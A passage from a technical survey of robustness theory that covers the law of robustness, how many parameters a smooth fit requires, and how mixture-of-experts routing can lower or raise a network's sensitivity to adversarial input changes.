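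The ranges overlap, and the law comes closer than the old rule of one parameter per equation, which would predict on the order of 10⁴ parameters. But nd is supposed to be a minimum, and a network with 200,000 parameters falls below it. The prediction and the observations agree to within about an order of magnitude, which is as close as we can expect from a law with unknown constants.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a smooth fit to ImageNet takes 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The estimate uses 14 million images with about 200,000 values each and assumes that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. The robustly trained ImageNet networks of 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters, and the paper raises the possibility that robust ImageNet models didn't exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

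That conclusion depends heavily on the dimension and number of images used in the calculation. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which would give 560 million parameters, well within the range of networks at the time. They warn that such estimates may be too low, because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The number of images is also debatable, because most robustness experiments train on the 1,000-class subset, which has about 1.3 million images. Using that number would lower every parameter estimate about tenfold.

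The law also describes different quantities from those measured in experiments. The theorem uses the l2 distance, whereas the MNIST attacks had an l-infinity limit. The theorem relates training error to the steepest slope anywhere, but the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between these measures a "fantastic open problem".

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made some progress on it. Let R be a model's training error on clean inputs and ρ the attacker's l2 limit. They proved that the model's error on attacked test data exceeds its error on attacked training data by at least

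σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

If σ² = 0.25, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, a model that fits its training labels perfectly has a gap of at least 0.21. This is because no model's expected test error can be below the noise level, but a smooth model that has memorised its labels still has a low error when an attacker moves the training inputs a little. A smooth fit to noisy training data therefore doesn't guarantee robust predictions on new data. The argument applies to all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, however many parameters they have, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would have a smaller gap.

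### Which parameters count

The law has no term for computation, so two networks with the same number of parameters have essentially the same floor, even if one does a hundred times as much arithmetic per input as the other. Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight once, however often the network uses it. The convolutional layer in the earlier example therefore adds only 36,864 to p. Reusing those weights affects only J, which appears in the law only inside a logarithm.

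Depth has a larger effect on the general bound, which becomes √(nd/(Dp)) for a network with D layers. Taken at face value, this favours putting parameters into depth over width. But the factor D nearly disappears if the layers don't stretch their inputs too much, meaning that the product of their largest stretching factors grows only polynomially. Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth makes as much difference as the weaker bound would allow.

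They also prove a version for sparse weight vectors, in which s·log p replaces p if at most s of the p weights are non-zero. This version covers pruned networks, so a network with 100 million possible weights, of which a million are non-zero, counts as having about a million, apart from the logarithmic factor. They use the same result to argue that the law still applies to distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one.

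When this version is applied to a mixture of experts, s should be the total number of parameters, not the number of active ones, because an expert that is idle on one input still has non-zero weights, which it uses on other inputs. In the expert layer described at the start, going from 2 to 32 experts with two active raises the number of parameters from 9.4 million to 151 million. If the law held for a model made up mostly of such layers, its floor on L would fall by a factor of four, with almost no change in computation.

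The total parameter count can still overstate how many parameters a model effectively has. In a two-layer ReLU network, each neuron puts a kink in the function along some hyperplane, and Shmalo proved a version of the law that counts distinct kinks instead of neurons. A thousand neurons that bend the function along the same hyperplane count as one. The result doesn't extend to expert layers, but by analogy, experts that have all learned the same thing, or that the router never picks, may also inflate the total.

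### Hard routing and functions with jumps

Top-k routing violates the condition that outputs vary smoothly with the weights. Suppose a layer runs only the most probable expert for each input and multiplies that expert's output by its probability. If two experts each have a probability of about 0.5, a tiny change in the router's weights can swap one for the other. If their outputs are 0.2 and 0.8, the layer's output jumps from about 0.1 to about 0.4, and no finite J allows a jump of that size from an arbitrarily small change in the weights.

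The same jump occurs when the weights stay fixed and the input crosses the boundary between the two experts. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so any lower bound on that constant is trivially true. Running every expert and weighting the outputs by smooth probabilities would restore both conditions but lose the saving in computation.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid the problem by measuring robustness in the space of inputs. They define the class stability S of a classifier as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. It depends only on where the labels change, so jumps in the underlying scores don't matter. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, it also stays the same when the scores are rescaled.

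Their law applies to a finite collection of classifiers. Let P be the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers in it, and suppose P is at least n. If even the best of them makes some errors on the true distribution, and one of them has a training error lower than that by ε, then with high probability

S < (constant/ε) · √( cP/(nd) )

apart from a second term of order 1/√d, which matters only when P is close to n. The inputs must again satisfy isoperimetry, and there are two technical conditions: the input space must be connected, and the region with the positive label must include its own boundary. Since P plays the role of the parameter count, a classifier with about n parameters that fits its data has decision boundaries within about 1/√d of a typical input. Keeping them at a constant distance takes about nd parameters.

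The argument needs additional conditions when the collection of classifiers is infinite. Von Berg and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose label is the sign of the score w·tanh(x). Setting w to 0.001 or −0.001 gives nearly identical scores but opposite labels almost everywhere, so a grid of weights no longer represents all the classifiers. They restore the argument by requiring a smooth score function, which again excludes hard routing, and measuring the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant.

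The finite version may still be enough. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, and a 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 values. A network with p such weights is therefore one of at most 65,536^p functions, so P is at most about 11p. This also holds for networks with top-k routing, where p is again the total number of parameters. The law would therefore limit the class stability of a routed network, and the limit would rise as experts are added.

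This is an inference, because von Berg and colleagues don't discuss routing, though they mention networks with quantised weights, spiking networks and transformers as possible applications. A practical complication is that when an expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, the output for one image can depend on the other images in its batch. In that case, the network is no longer a single function of its input.

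To test the link between size and stability, they trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, 128 to 2,048 neurons wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Each network had to reach 99% accuracy on its training data. They then estimated the distance to the decision boundary by running several l2 attacks and recording the smallest change that altered the label. In most cases, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy.

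The same trend appeared in MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so their scores have jumps. These networks are the closest the experiments come to hard routing. Von Berg and colleagues take the trend as a sign that the proof requires smoothness for infinite collections only for convenience.

Among the eight-layer networks on MNIST, however, stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, while the widest had needed only two. Longer training tends to push decision boundaries further from the data. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. On artificial Gaussian data, the trend depended on the variance. When the variance was large, which weakens the isoperimetry assumption, the widest networks became less stable.

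These results don't isolate the effect of adding parameters, because wider networks also use more computation. The attacks also only approximate the distance to the decision boundary. If an attack misses a closer boundary, the network looks more stable than it is. Attacks failed outright most often on the widest networks, and these failures were recorded as the largest distance tried.

### Large models that stay sensitive

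A lower bound on L rules out small smooth models, but it leaves large ones free to be as steep as they like. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, give an example in which size never helps. They measure sensitivity at a test input z as

‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖

the length of the input times the length of the gradient there. Multiplied by the relative size of an attacker's change, this gives approximately the largest change in output that the attacker can cause. A robust model keeps it constant as the dataset and the dimension grow.

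The first model Bombari and colleagues study uses random features. It is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the second. Gradient descent then finds the smallest second-layer weights that fit the data. They proved that, for many common activations, this model's sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), no matter how many neurons it has. This lower bound doubles when the amount of data grows 64-fold. With enough neurons, the law of robustness would allow a smooth fit, but training this model doesn't produce one.

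The theorem requires that the number of examples stay well below d^1.5 and that the activation's average slope over normally distributed inputs not be zero. The function tanh meets the second condition, but x² doesn't, because its positive and negative slopes cancel.

The second model, the neural tangent kernel, adjusts the first layer. It is a linear approximation to a two-layer network around its starting weights. With an even activation, one that gives x and −x the same output, the model's sensitivity is at most about √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. That matches the law's lower bound, so nd parameters are both necessary and sufficient for this model. The proof also requires the number of neurons to be at most on the order of d. A robust fit needs at least about n neurons, so the guarantee only covers datasets with no more than about d examples, and MNIST has 77 times that many.

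Models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ greatly in sensitivity because of their activation function. In simulations with 400 to 1,600 examples, sensitivity kept falling as either kind of model grew when the activation was x², but levelled off when it was tanh. In the tangent-kernel model, the tanh plateau was about ten times as high as the values for x². Data from MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed a similar difference.

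The experiments on dense vision networks also support this, since some reshaped networks with fewer parameters were more robust than the standard one. For mixtures of experts, a lower floor therefore makes a smoother network possible, but whether additional experts produce one depends on the router and the training procedure.

### Weaker assumptions about the data

Nobody knows how well photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption and asked only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They still obtain a lower bound, L ≥ ε·√(n/p), but the factor d is gone. It came from the extreme concentration of smooth functions on isoperimetric data, and a general distribution has no such property. Bubeck and Sellke describe an intermediate case, in which the data satisfy a weaker kind of concentration called a Poincaré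 inequality. The number of parameters needed for a constant L differs greatly between the three:

| Assumption about the inputs | Floor on L | Parameters for constant L | With MNIST's n and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | nd | 47 million |
| Poincaré inequality | n√d/p | n√d | 1.7 million |
| Bounded only | √(n/p) | n | 60,000 |

The bound in the last row holds for any way of measuring distance, including the l-infinity distance used in most image attacks. This argument can't rule out a smooth fit to MNIST with 60,000 parameters, but it doesn't show that 60,000 would be enough. Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that the stronger requirement may be unnecessary for real images, because there are robust CIFAR-10 models with around a million parameters.

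They also prove that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), regardless of the number of parameters. As n grows, the data points become crowded, and fitting neighbours with different noise requires a steep function. More and colleagues derive the same order from the loss on attacked inputs. The limit is mild for realistic sizes. With 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.01 for 784 dimensions and about 2 for an effective dimension of 15. The limit becomes serious only when the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

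### How many parameters robust memorization needs

Robust memorization is a weaker requirement than a small Lipschitz constant. The network must give the right label at every point within a distance μ of each training example, but its output elsewhere is unconstrained. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) works out how many parameters a ReLU network needs to do this for any dataset of n examples. The result assumes nothing about noise or the data distribution, so it describes the worst case.

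The number of parameters needed to fit n examples in d dimensions robustly depends on ρ, the ratio of the protected radius μ to half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. At ρ = 1 the protected regions of two such examples touch, and no continuous function can label both regions correctly. Without any robustness, about √n parameters are enough, because deep constructions can store labels very efficiently. Kim and colleagues showed that a very small amount of robustness, with ρ below 1/(5n√d), needs only the same order of parameters. Above that threshold, the number in their constructions grows, first as n·d^(1/4)·√ρ and then, once ρ exceeds 1/(5√d), as n·d²·ρ⁴.

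They also proved that, for some datasets, the first layer needs at least ρ²·d neurons when n is larger than d. For a dataset of MNIST's size and ρ = 0.5, that means 196 neurons, each with 784 incoming weights, or about 154,000 parameters. Their construction for the same case uses on the order of 2.3 billion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Robustness requires more parameters as the radius grows, but at radii of practical interest the lower and upper bounds are still four orders of magnitude apart.

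A network must also be wide enough to fit data robustly. A network with a fixed width, 12 neurons per layer in one known construction, can memorise any number of examples if it is deep enough. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) proves that a fixed-width network can't do this robustly. If the width k is smaller than the input dimension d, the largest robustness radius the network can guarantee shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/k), where n is the number of examples. At width 10, a hundred times as much data cuts the radius by a factor of about 2.5. Growing the width with the logarithm of n is both necessary and sufficient to keep the radius fixed as the dataset grows.

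In these constructions, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. The networks are dense, so every input uses all the weights in every layer. The results therefore quantify how many parameters a network must store to be robust, but they leave open how many of those it could skip on any one input.

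## How dividing the data among experts can lower sensitivity

When an attacker changes the input to a mixture of experts, the output can change both because the experts respond to the new input and because the router weights them differently. Puigcerver and colleagues isolated the experts' response by assuming that the data are already divided among the experts and that an attacked input stays with its original expert. The mixture is then only as sensitive as its most sensitive expert. Under these assumptions, dividing the data lowers sensitivity if every expert, fitting only part of the data, is less sensitive than a single model that fits all of it.

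### Linear experts with a fixed split

Both models are linear and have no constant term. Stack N inputs of D numbers each as the rows of a matrix X, with their labels in y. The dense model uses the weights w that minimise ‖Xw − y‖². For the mixture, divide the examples into E groups (Xᵢ, yᵢ) and let expert i minimise ‖Xᵢwᵢ − yᵢ‖² on its own group. The solutions are

w = (XᵀX)†Xᵀy and wᵢ = (XᵢᵀXᵢ)†Xᵢᵀyᵢ

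where † is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest weight vector when several fit equally well. Under the l2 distance, the Lipschitz constants are simply ‖w‖ and ‖wᵢ‖.

Take two inputs, e₁ = (1, 0) with label 3 and e₂ = (0, 1) with label 4. The dense model's weights are (3, 4), with length 5. A model with one expert per input has expert weights (3, 0) and (0, 4), with lengths 3 and 4. Both models fit the labels exactly.

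Suppose an attacker moves e₁ to (1, 0.1). The dense output rises from 3 to 3.4 because the weight of 4, which is needed only to fit e₂, now multiplies 0.1. Expert 1 still outputs 3. An attacker who can move the input by 0.1 in any direction can change the dense output by up to 0.5, but expert 1's output by only up to 0.3.

### What happens when the groups overlap

The example works neatly because the two inputs are at right angles. If every input in one group is at right angles to every input in the other groups, the dense weight vector is the sum of the experts' vectors. The experts' vectors are also at right angles to each other, so ‖w‖² = Σ‖wᵢ‖² by Pythagoras' theorem.

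Theorem 1 of Puigcerver and colleagues extends this to groups that are only roughly orthogonal. Choose one subspace per group, all orthogonal to each other, and let Pᵢ be the projection onto the i-th. Two numbers (not attack limits, despite the symbol) then measure how far the data depart from the ideal:

in-subspace distance: ‖Pᵢ(XᵀX)† − (XᵢᵀXᵢ)†‖ ≤ ε₁ for every i

cross-subspace distance: ‖(XᵢᵀXᵢ)†z‖ ≤ ε₂ · ‖z‖ for every z in the span of another group's inputs

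If each subspace captures its own group well, ε₁ is small. If inputs from one group have almost no component along another group's directions, ε₂ is small. The theorem states that

‖w‖² ≥ Σᵢ [ ‖wᵢ‖ − ε₁ · ‖Xᵀy‖ − ε₂ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖Xⱼᵀyⱼ‖ ]²

where a negative bracket counts as zero. The proof cuts w into its projections onto the subspaces, whose squared lengths add up, and shows that the i-th piece can fall short of ‖wᵢ‖ by no more than the two error terms.

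This guarantee weakens quickly as the angle between the inputs shrinks. Suppose we tilt the second input to (0.1, 0.995), which is 84 degrees from the first, and keep its label. The dense weights now have length 4.78, still more than the experts' 3 and 4. But even with well-chosen subspaces, the theorem only guarantees a dense length of at least about 3.4, less than the steeper expert's 4. The experts' actual advantage lasts until the angle shrinks to 41 degrees, where it vanishes. It returns at smaller angles because a dense model has to be steep to give nearby inputs different labels.

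### Where the factor of √E comes from

If the E groups are orthogonal and the experts' weight vectors are equally long, the dense model's weight vector is √E times as long as each expert's, or about 5.7 times as long with 32 experts. In the example, the two experts' vectors differ in length, so the steepest expert's Lipschitz constant is 0.8 times the dense model's. With equal lengths it would be 1/√2, or about 0.71 times.

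The law of robustness gives the same factor. A dense linear model has D parameters, so the lower bound √(ND/p) becomes √N. E experts have ED parameters in total, which reduces the bound to √(N/E). With 100 orthogonal inputs of length 1 and labels of +1 or −1, the dense model's weights have length 10. With four experts that take 25 inputs each, each expert's weights have length 5, and with 25 experts that take four inputs each, they have length 2. Puigcerver and colleagues conclude that the law's lower bound is achievable in this ideal case.

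The mixture is smoother because it leaves out weights that an input doesn't need, so its smoothness doesn't show that adding parameters helps. In the two-point example, the experts store four numbers, but two are zero and the other two are the dense model's own weights. Similarly, for any orthogonal groups, the experts together have no more non-zero weights than the dense model if the coordinate axes are aligned with the subspaces. The best case therefore supports using parameters selectively, but it gives little evidence about whether a model needs more of them.

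The computation matches only because the split is given rather than computed by a router. A linear router has one weight per input number for each expert, so scoring E linear experts takes as much arithmetic as running all of them. The router's computation matters much less in a transformer, where an expert is thousands of times larger than its row in the router.

### When the dense model fits worse

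Puigcerver and colleagues also give a case in which the experts are steeper than the dense model. Let x have length 1, and give x and −x the same label, 3. Any weight that raises the dense model's prediction for one input lowers it for the other, so its least-squares solution is zero. The experts fit one input each, with weights 3x and −3x, both of length 3. They match both labels exactly, while the dense model is smooth only because it predicts 0 for every input, which gives it a squared error of 9 on each of the two. If we tilt one input so that the two are 172 degrees apart, the dense model can fit both labels, but its weights then have length 43, while the experts' still have length 3.

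If the dense linear model fits every label exactly, no expert can be steeper than it, whether or not the groups are orthogonal. The dense weights fit each group's labels, and each expert uses the shortest weights that fit its own group, so an expert's weights cannot be longer than the dense weights.

Noisy labels usually make splitting the data less effective at lowering sensitivity, because each expert has fewer examples over which to average out the noise. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with 100 dimensions of variance 1, and the label noise also has variance 1. In a dense model trained on 12,800 examples, the noise adds about 0.008 to the squared length of the weights on average. In each of 32 experts trained on 400 examples, it adds about 0.33.

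The missing constant term also exaggerates the contrast in both small examples. With one, a dense model could fit x and −x with a slope of zero, and e₁ and e₂ with a slope of 0.71 instead of 5. Experts with one input each would have a slope of zero in both examples.

Theorem 2, in the appendix to the same paper, drops the requirement that groups be nearly orthogonal and asks instead that their sub-problems differ enough. Suppose the labels in group i follow their own linear rule βᵢ exactly. Expert i learns βᵢ, and the dense model learns a compromise w between all the rules. If, for some γ between 0 and 1,

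‖βᵢ − w‖ ≥ (1 + 1/√γ) · ‖βᵢ‖ for every i

then every expert's Lipschitz constant is at most √γ times the dense model's. In words, each group's rule has to be far from the compromise. The full version adds terms for noise and non-linear effects. It also requires each group's inputs to spread in all D directions, which rules out exactly orthogonal groups.

Different rules alone aren't enough. If the inputs vary in the same way in every group, the compromise is an ordinary weighted average of the rules and can't be longer than the longest of them, so the condition fails for any γ below 1. Two equally large groups with opposite rules would again give a dense weight of zero and a bad fit. The condition is also strict. For nearly orthogonal groups with equally long rules, it holds only when there are at least five groups. With 32 groups, it guarantees a factor of about 0.22, while the true factor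 is about 0.18.

### How real experts divide their inputs

Orthogonal groups have to divide the available directions among themselves. If a transformer represents each token by 768 numbers, 32 such groups would get 24 directions each on average. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested how close trained models come to this. For three layers in each of six language models, they calculated the ratio of the distance between different experts' input subspaces to the local variation in the subspace within one expert's inputs. This ratio would be well above 1 if experts handled separate directions, but it ranged from 0.776 to 1.060.

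This is evidence against anything like the full √E advantage in these models, though it isn't quite a direct test of Theorem 1. The measure subtracts each group's average input, so it misses groups that differ mainly in their averages. The routers also don't divide tokens arbitrarily. Tian and colleagues found that the experts chosen for a token explained its representation better than alternative sets of experts with similar loads, which left a median of 28% more of it unexplained.

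The experts' advantage also depends on the type of attack. Under an l-infinity limit, which most attacks on images use, the largest change in a linear model's output depends on the sum of its absolute weights, not on the length of the weight vector. For e₁ and e₂, this sum is 7 for the dense model and 3 and 4 for the experts. But if the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and both have the label 1, the dense weights are (1.41, 0) and each expert's weights equal its input. The sum is then 1.41 for all three models, so the experts are no less sensitive than the dense model, even though the inputs are still orthogonal.

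### Nonlinear experts

For nonlinear experts, the law of robustness suggests a similar gain from splitting the data. If an expert is as large as the dense model but has to fit only N/E examples, the lower bound on its sensitivity is smaller by a factor of √E, provided that its group's data meet the law's assumptions. The expert's actual sensitivity may still be higher than this bound.

Upper bounds on sensitivity don't show a gain from adding experts either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) bounds how strongly a transformer block with nonlinear experts responds to its input under a fixed routing pattern. The bound depends on the sizes of the block's components but not on the total number of experts.

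Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, allow the router's weights to change with the input. Let F_y and F_k be the mixture's scores, between 0 and 1, for the correct class y and a rival k. Write aᵢ(x) for the router's weight on expert i, rᵢ for that weight's Lipschitz constant, and L with subscripts i,y and i,k for the Lipschitz constants of expert i's two scores. The prediction can't change within a distance of

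min over k of (F_y(x) − F_k(x)) / Σᵢ [ 2rᵢ + aᵢ(x) · (Lᵢ,y + Lᵢ,k) ]

This bound is a special case of their bound for a blend of a standard and a robust mixture, with all the weight on the robust one. The experts' part of the denominator is a weighted average, so adding equally smooth experts doesn't increase it. If the router's weights didn't vary with the input, the lead were 0.5 and every expert's constant were 1, the guaranteed distance would be 0.25, and halving the experts' constants would double it. But the router's part is a sum over all the experts, so it can grow with their number.

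Zhang and colleagues' separate theorem for a single mixture gives a larger distance, but its proof includes only the change in the correct class's score. If that class leads by 0.4, its score could fall by 0.3 while the rival's rises by 0.3, and the label would flip. The bound that includes both changes is safer, but it takes the experts' Lipschitz constants as given, so it can't show whether dividing the data reduces them. It also assumes that the router's weights vary smoothly, whereas the paper's main experiments use top-1 routing.

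### The same number of parameters, and a learned split

If the benefit comes from leaving weights out, it should remain when the mixture has no more parameters than the dense model. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, proved a result of this kind for random noise. In their linear model, each group of inputs has its own block of features, with all other features set to zero before noise is added to every feature. Each expert stores weights only for its own block, so the experts together have as many weights as the dense model.

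Suppose there are ten equally common groups, each with a rule of length 1, and that each feature has signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. The paper's formulas give the best possible mixture an expected squared error of 0.09 and the best dense model 0.5. The dense model picks up noise from nine irrelevant blocks. Halving all its weights limits this noise but also makes it underestimate the signal. Even then, its weights have a total length of 1.58, compared with 0.91 for each expert. The dense model is therefore more sensitive and less accurate than the mixture, although they have the same total number of parameters.

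In a simulation with a perfect router, the benefit also persisted when the blocks overlapped. As Sun and colleagues added an increasingly strong signal shared by all the features, the mixture's lead in classification accuracy fell only from 9.7 to 9.1 points. With features from T5-small, a small language model, mixtures of linear classifiers lost less accuracy under strong random noise than three regularised dense classifiers on three of four datasets, but more on the fourth, a news classification task.

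A router can learn such a split if the groups are distinct enough. Sun and colleagues prove that a standard statistical classifier routes almost perfectly in their block model, given a number of examples polynomial in the dimension. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that a router trained by gradient descent learns, with high probability, to send each cluster of data to suitable experts. *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (2025) models the data as Gaussian clusters and shows that a router's chance of picking the wrong expert falls exponentially as it separates the clusters better.

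These results are about typical inputs or random noise, but an attacker can steer an input to the wrong expert. Sun and colleagues analyse an input from one group to which someone adds a stronger signal from another, so that the router picks the second group's expert. That expert has no weights for the original signal, so the signal has no effect on its output. The dense model still uses the signal, and in some cases makes the smaller error. With top-k routing, even a tiny change can be enough to switch experts, since, as *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out, arbitrarily close inputs can activate quite different experts.

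Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, found that changes to the input altered the selected experts for more than half of the tokens in two language models. They therefore require only that the experts chosen after an attack stay within a larger pool, instead of assuming a fixed split. Their method estimates how often each expert is chosen when random words are masked, and uses this to certify the pool. It then certifies the predictions of the network restricted to that pool. The guarantee holds with high probability for changes of up to a certain number of words.

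On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, attacks broke more than 30% of the guarantees from existing methods. The new method reduced such violations, in the best case to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the existing methods' violations to changes in routing, but this explanation is doubtful. Those methods take majority votes over randomly masked copies of the text, and the mathematics behind the votes works for any fixed function of the input, including one with jumps. A routed network is normally such a function, so the violations may have another cause.

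## How switching between experts can raise sensitivity

Dividing the data among experts can make each expert smoother, but this helps only if an attacked input stays with its original expert. The attack can also change which expert is chosen, because the router bases its choice on the same input. Lemma 1 of Puigcerver and colleagues bounds the sensitivity that routing adds in a smooth mixture, which runs every expert and weights each output by the router's probability for that expert. Such a mixture has a gradient everywhere, so the router's contribution is easy to isolate.

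### The router term

Suppose expert i outputs a single number, fᵢ(x), and the router scores it by multiplying the input by a vector sᵢ. The mixture's output is Σ pᵢ·fᵢ, and the product rule splits its gradient in two:

∇f = Σ pᵢ·∇fᵢ + Σ fᵢ·∇pᵢ

The first sum is the experts' own response to the input, averaged with the router's weights. The second is the effect of the weights changing. Differentiating the router's probabilities gives ∇pᵢ = pᵢ·(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the probability-weighted average of the router vectors. If Lᵢ is expert i's Lipschitz constant, the lemma follows:

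‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ Σ pᵢ·Lᵢ + ‖ Σ pᵢ·fᵢ·(sᵢ − s̄) ‖

With two experts, s₁ − s̄ equals p₂·(s₁ − s₂) and s₂ − s̄ equals −p₁·(s₁ − s₂), so the router term becomes

p₁·p₂·|f₁ − f₂|·‖s₁ − s₂‖

If the router gives both experts a probability of 1/2 and the two router vectors are a distance of 4 apart, the term is 2 when the experts output 1 and −1, but only 0.1 when they output 1 and 0.9. With the same router vectors but probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, outputs of 1 and −1 add only 0.08. To keep the term small, experts therefore need similar outputs where the router's probabilities are nearly equal, but their outputs can differ elsewhere. If the experts gave identical outputs everywhere, the term would be zero, but the extra parameters would be wasted.

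Making the router switch more sharply between experts doesn't solve the problem. If the two experts always output 1 and −1, making the router vectors ten times as long raises the peak slope of the combined output from 2 to 20, although the steep region becomes a tenth as wide. As the vectors grow without limit, the output approaches a jump between 1 and −1.

The router term doesn't have to grow with the number of experts. The vectors sᵢ − s̄ average to zero, so subtracting the mixture's output from every fᵢ doesn't change the sum. The term is therefore the length of the covariance between the experts' outputs and their router vectors. If the outputs stay between −1 and 1 and no router vector is longer than R, the term is at most R, however many experts there are. Zhang, Xu and colleagues add up the router's sensitivity over all the experts, which gives a looser bound.

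The term changes the earlier example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the dense model had a slope of 5 and the experts had slopes of 3 and 4. With router vectors (2, −2) and (−2, 2), each input gets its own expert with a probability of 0.98, and the slopes at the two inputs rise only to 3.2 and 4.2. At (10, 10), however, the router gives each expert a probability of 0.5, the experts output 30 and 40, and the mixture's slope is 14.7. The slope grows without limit as both coordinates increase together. Puigcerver and colleagues note that for long inputs the router usually gives nearly all the probability to one expert, which removes the term, but this never happens where the scores are exactly tied. With linear experts and a learned router, the mixture's advantage over the dense model may therefore hold only in a limited region around the data.

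*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) derives a more general form of the result, in which soft routing adds sensitivity proportional to how far the routing weights move and how much the experts differ. It also describes a feedback effect that occurs only with multiple layers, in which an early error can change a later route and the new route can create more error.

### Where a top-k router jumps

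A top-k router switches experts abruptly. At the switch, the outgoing and incoming experts have equal scores, and so equal weights, while the other active experts' weights stay the same. The layer's output therefore jumps by that shared weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs. The lowest of k weights that sum to 1 is at most 1/k, so the jump can be the whole difference with one active expert, but is at most half of it with two and a quarter with four.

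How easily an input reaches a switch depends on its margin, which *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines as the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores. The same error can leave the experts unchanged when the margin is large and replace one of them when it is small. With a linear router, the distance from an input to the boundary between an active expert i and an inactive expert j is

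(score of i − score of j) / ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖

If the scores differ by 0.5 and the router vectors are 4 apart, a change of length 0.125 is enough to reach the boundary.

*Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for a router that mixes the experts' scores with one another. If the mixing shrinks differences between score vectors by a factor ρ, the unmixed scores have a Lipschitz constant Lₛ, and the margin is g, no change to the input smaller than g/(2ρLₛ) can alter the selection. Mixing also tends to bring the experts' scores closer together, so it makes routing safer only if it shrinks the margin less than the disturbance.

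### The geometry of the boundaries

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how these boundaries are arranged in the space of a layer's inputs. A linear router divides the space into cells, and every input in a cell uses the same k experts. If the experts are smooth, the output is smooth inside each cell, so all the jumps lie on the boundaries.

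At an order-1 boundary, one active and one inactive expert tie. At an order-n boundary, n + 1 experts tie at the threshold for selection. In three dimensions, order-1 boundaries are surfaces, order-2 boundaries are the edges where surfaces meet, and order-3 boundaries are corners. Ties that don't affect the selection, such as one between the two highest scores when k = 2, create no boundary.

A wall has no volume, but the region close to it does. Tran Huu and colleagues bound the share of a ball of radius R that lies within a distance ε of a wall. Apart from smaller terms, it is at most

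(2·ω_{D−1} / ω_D) · J · (ε/R)

where D is the number of dimensions, ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and J is the number of pairs of experts that could tie. There are 120 such pairs with 16 experts and 496 with 32. For D = 768, the factor in brackets is about 22. At ε/R = 0.00001, the bound is therefore 2.7% with 16 experts and 11% with 32. At ε/R = 0.001, it is above 100% in both cases and no longer tells us anything.

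Doubling the number of experts roughly quadruples this upper bound, but the actual volume near a wall may grow by less. The bound counts the whole plane on which two experts' scores are equal, but the plane is a wall only where those two experts are tied for the last active place. With more experts, that part of each plane is smaller. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, going from 16 to 32 experts would shrink the average gap between the second and third highest scores only from about 0.29 to 0.25 standard deviations. Adding experts would then bring inputs closer to a switch, but much more slowly than the number of pairs suggests.

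Much less volume lies near edges and corners than near walls, and the ratio of the volume near order-n boundaries to the volume near walls scales as (ε/R)ⁿ⁻¹. These theorems assume that there are fewer experts than input dimensions and that the router vectors are linearly independent, both of which are usually true. Volume in a ball is only a rough guide to where real inputs lie, though, because token representations may cluster near walls or far from them.

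### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Tran Huu and colleagues also ask whether a random disturbance would reach a boundary. They model it as Brownian motion, a path made of continual small random steps. Such a path reaches a wall sooner or later with probability 1, and almost surely doesn't hit an edge or corner first. If r is the distance to the nearest wall, scaled by the strength of the noise in that direction, the chance of reaching a wall by time t is at least

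2 · (1 − Φ(r/√t))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = 1, this gives 32% by time 1 and 62% by time 4. The proof follows the score gap between two experts, which is itself a one-dimensional Brownian motion and so must eventually reach zero. Reaching an edge would require two independent gaps to be zero at the same moment, which has probability zero.

A deliberate attack is far more efficient than a random path. By time 1, a random path in 768 dimensions has typically ended about 28 units from its start, but it has moved only about one unit towards or away from any particular wall. An attacker who knows the router can reach a wall one unit away with a change of one unit, and could reach a wall 28 units away with a change of 28 units. The attacker can also skip the nearest wall and choose one where the output jumps in a harmful direction. The result about edges and corners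 doesn't protect against an attacker either, because the attacker can aim for them.

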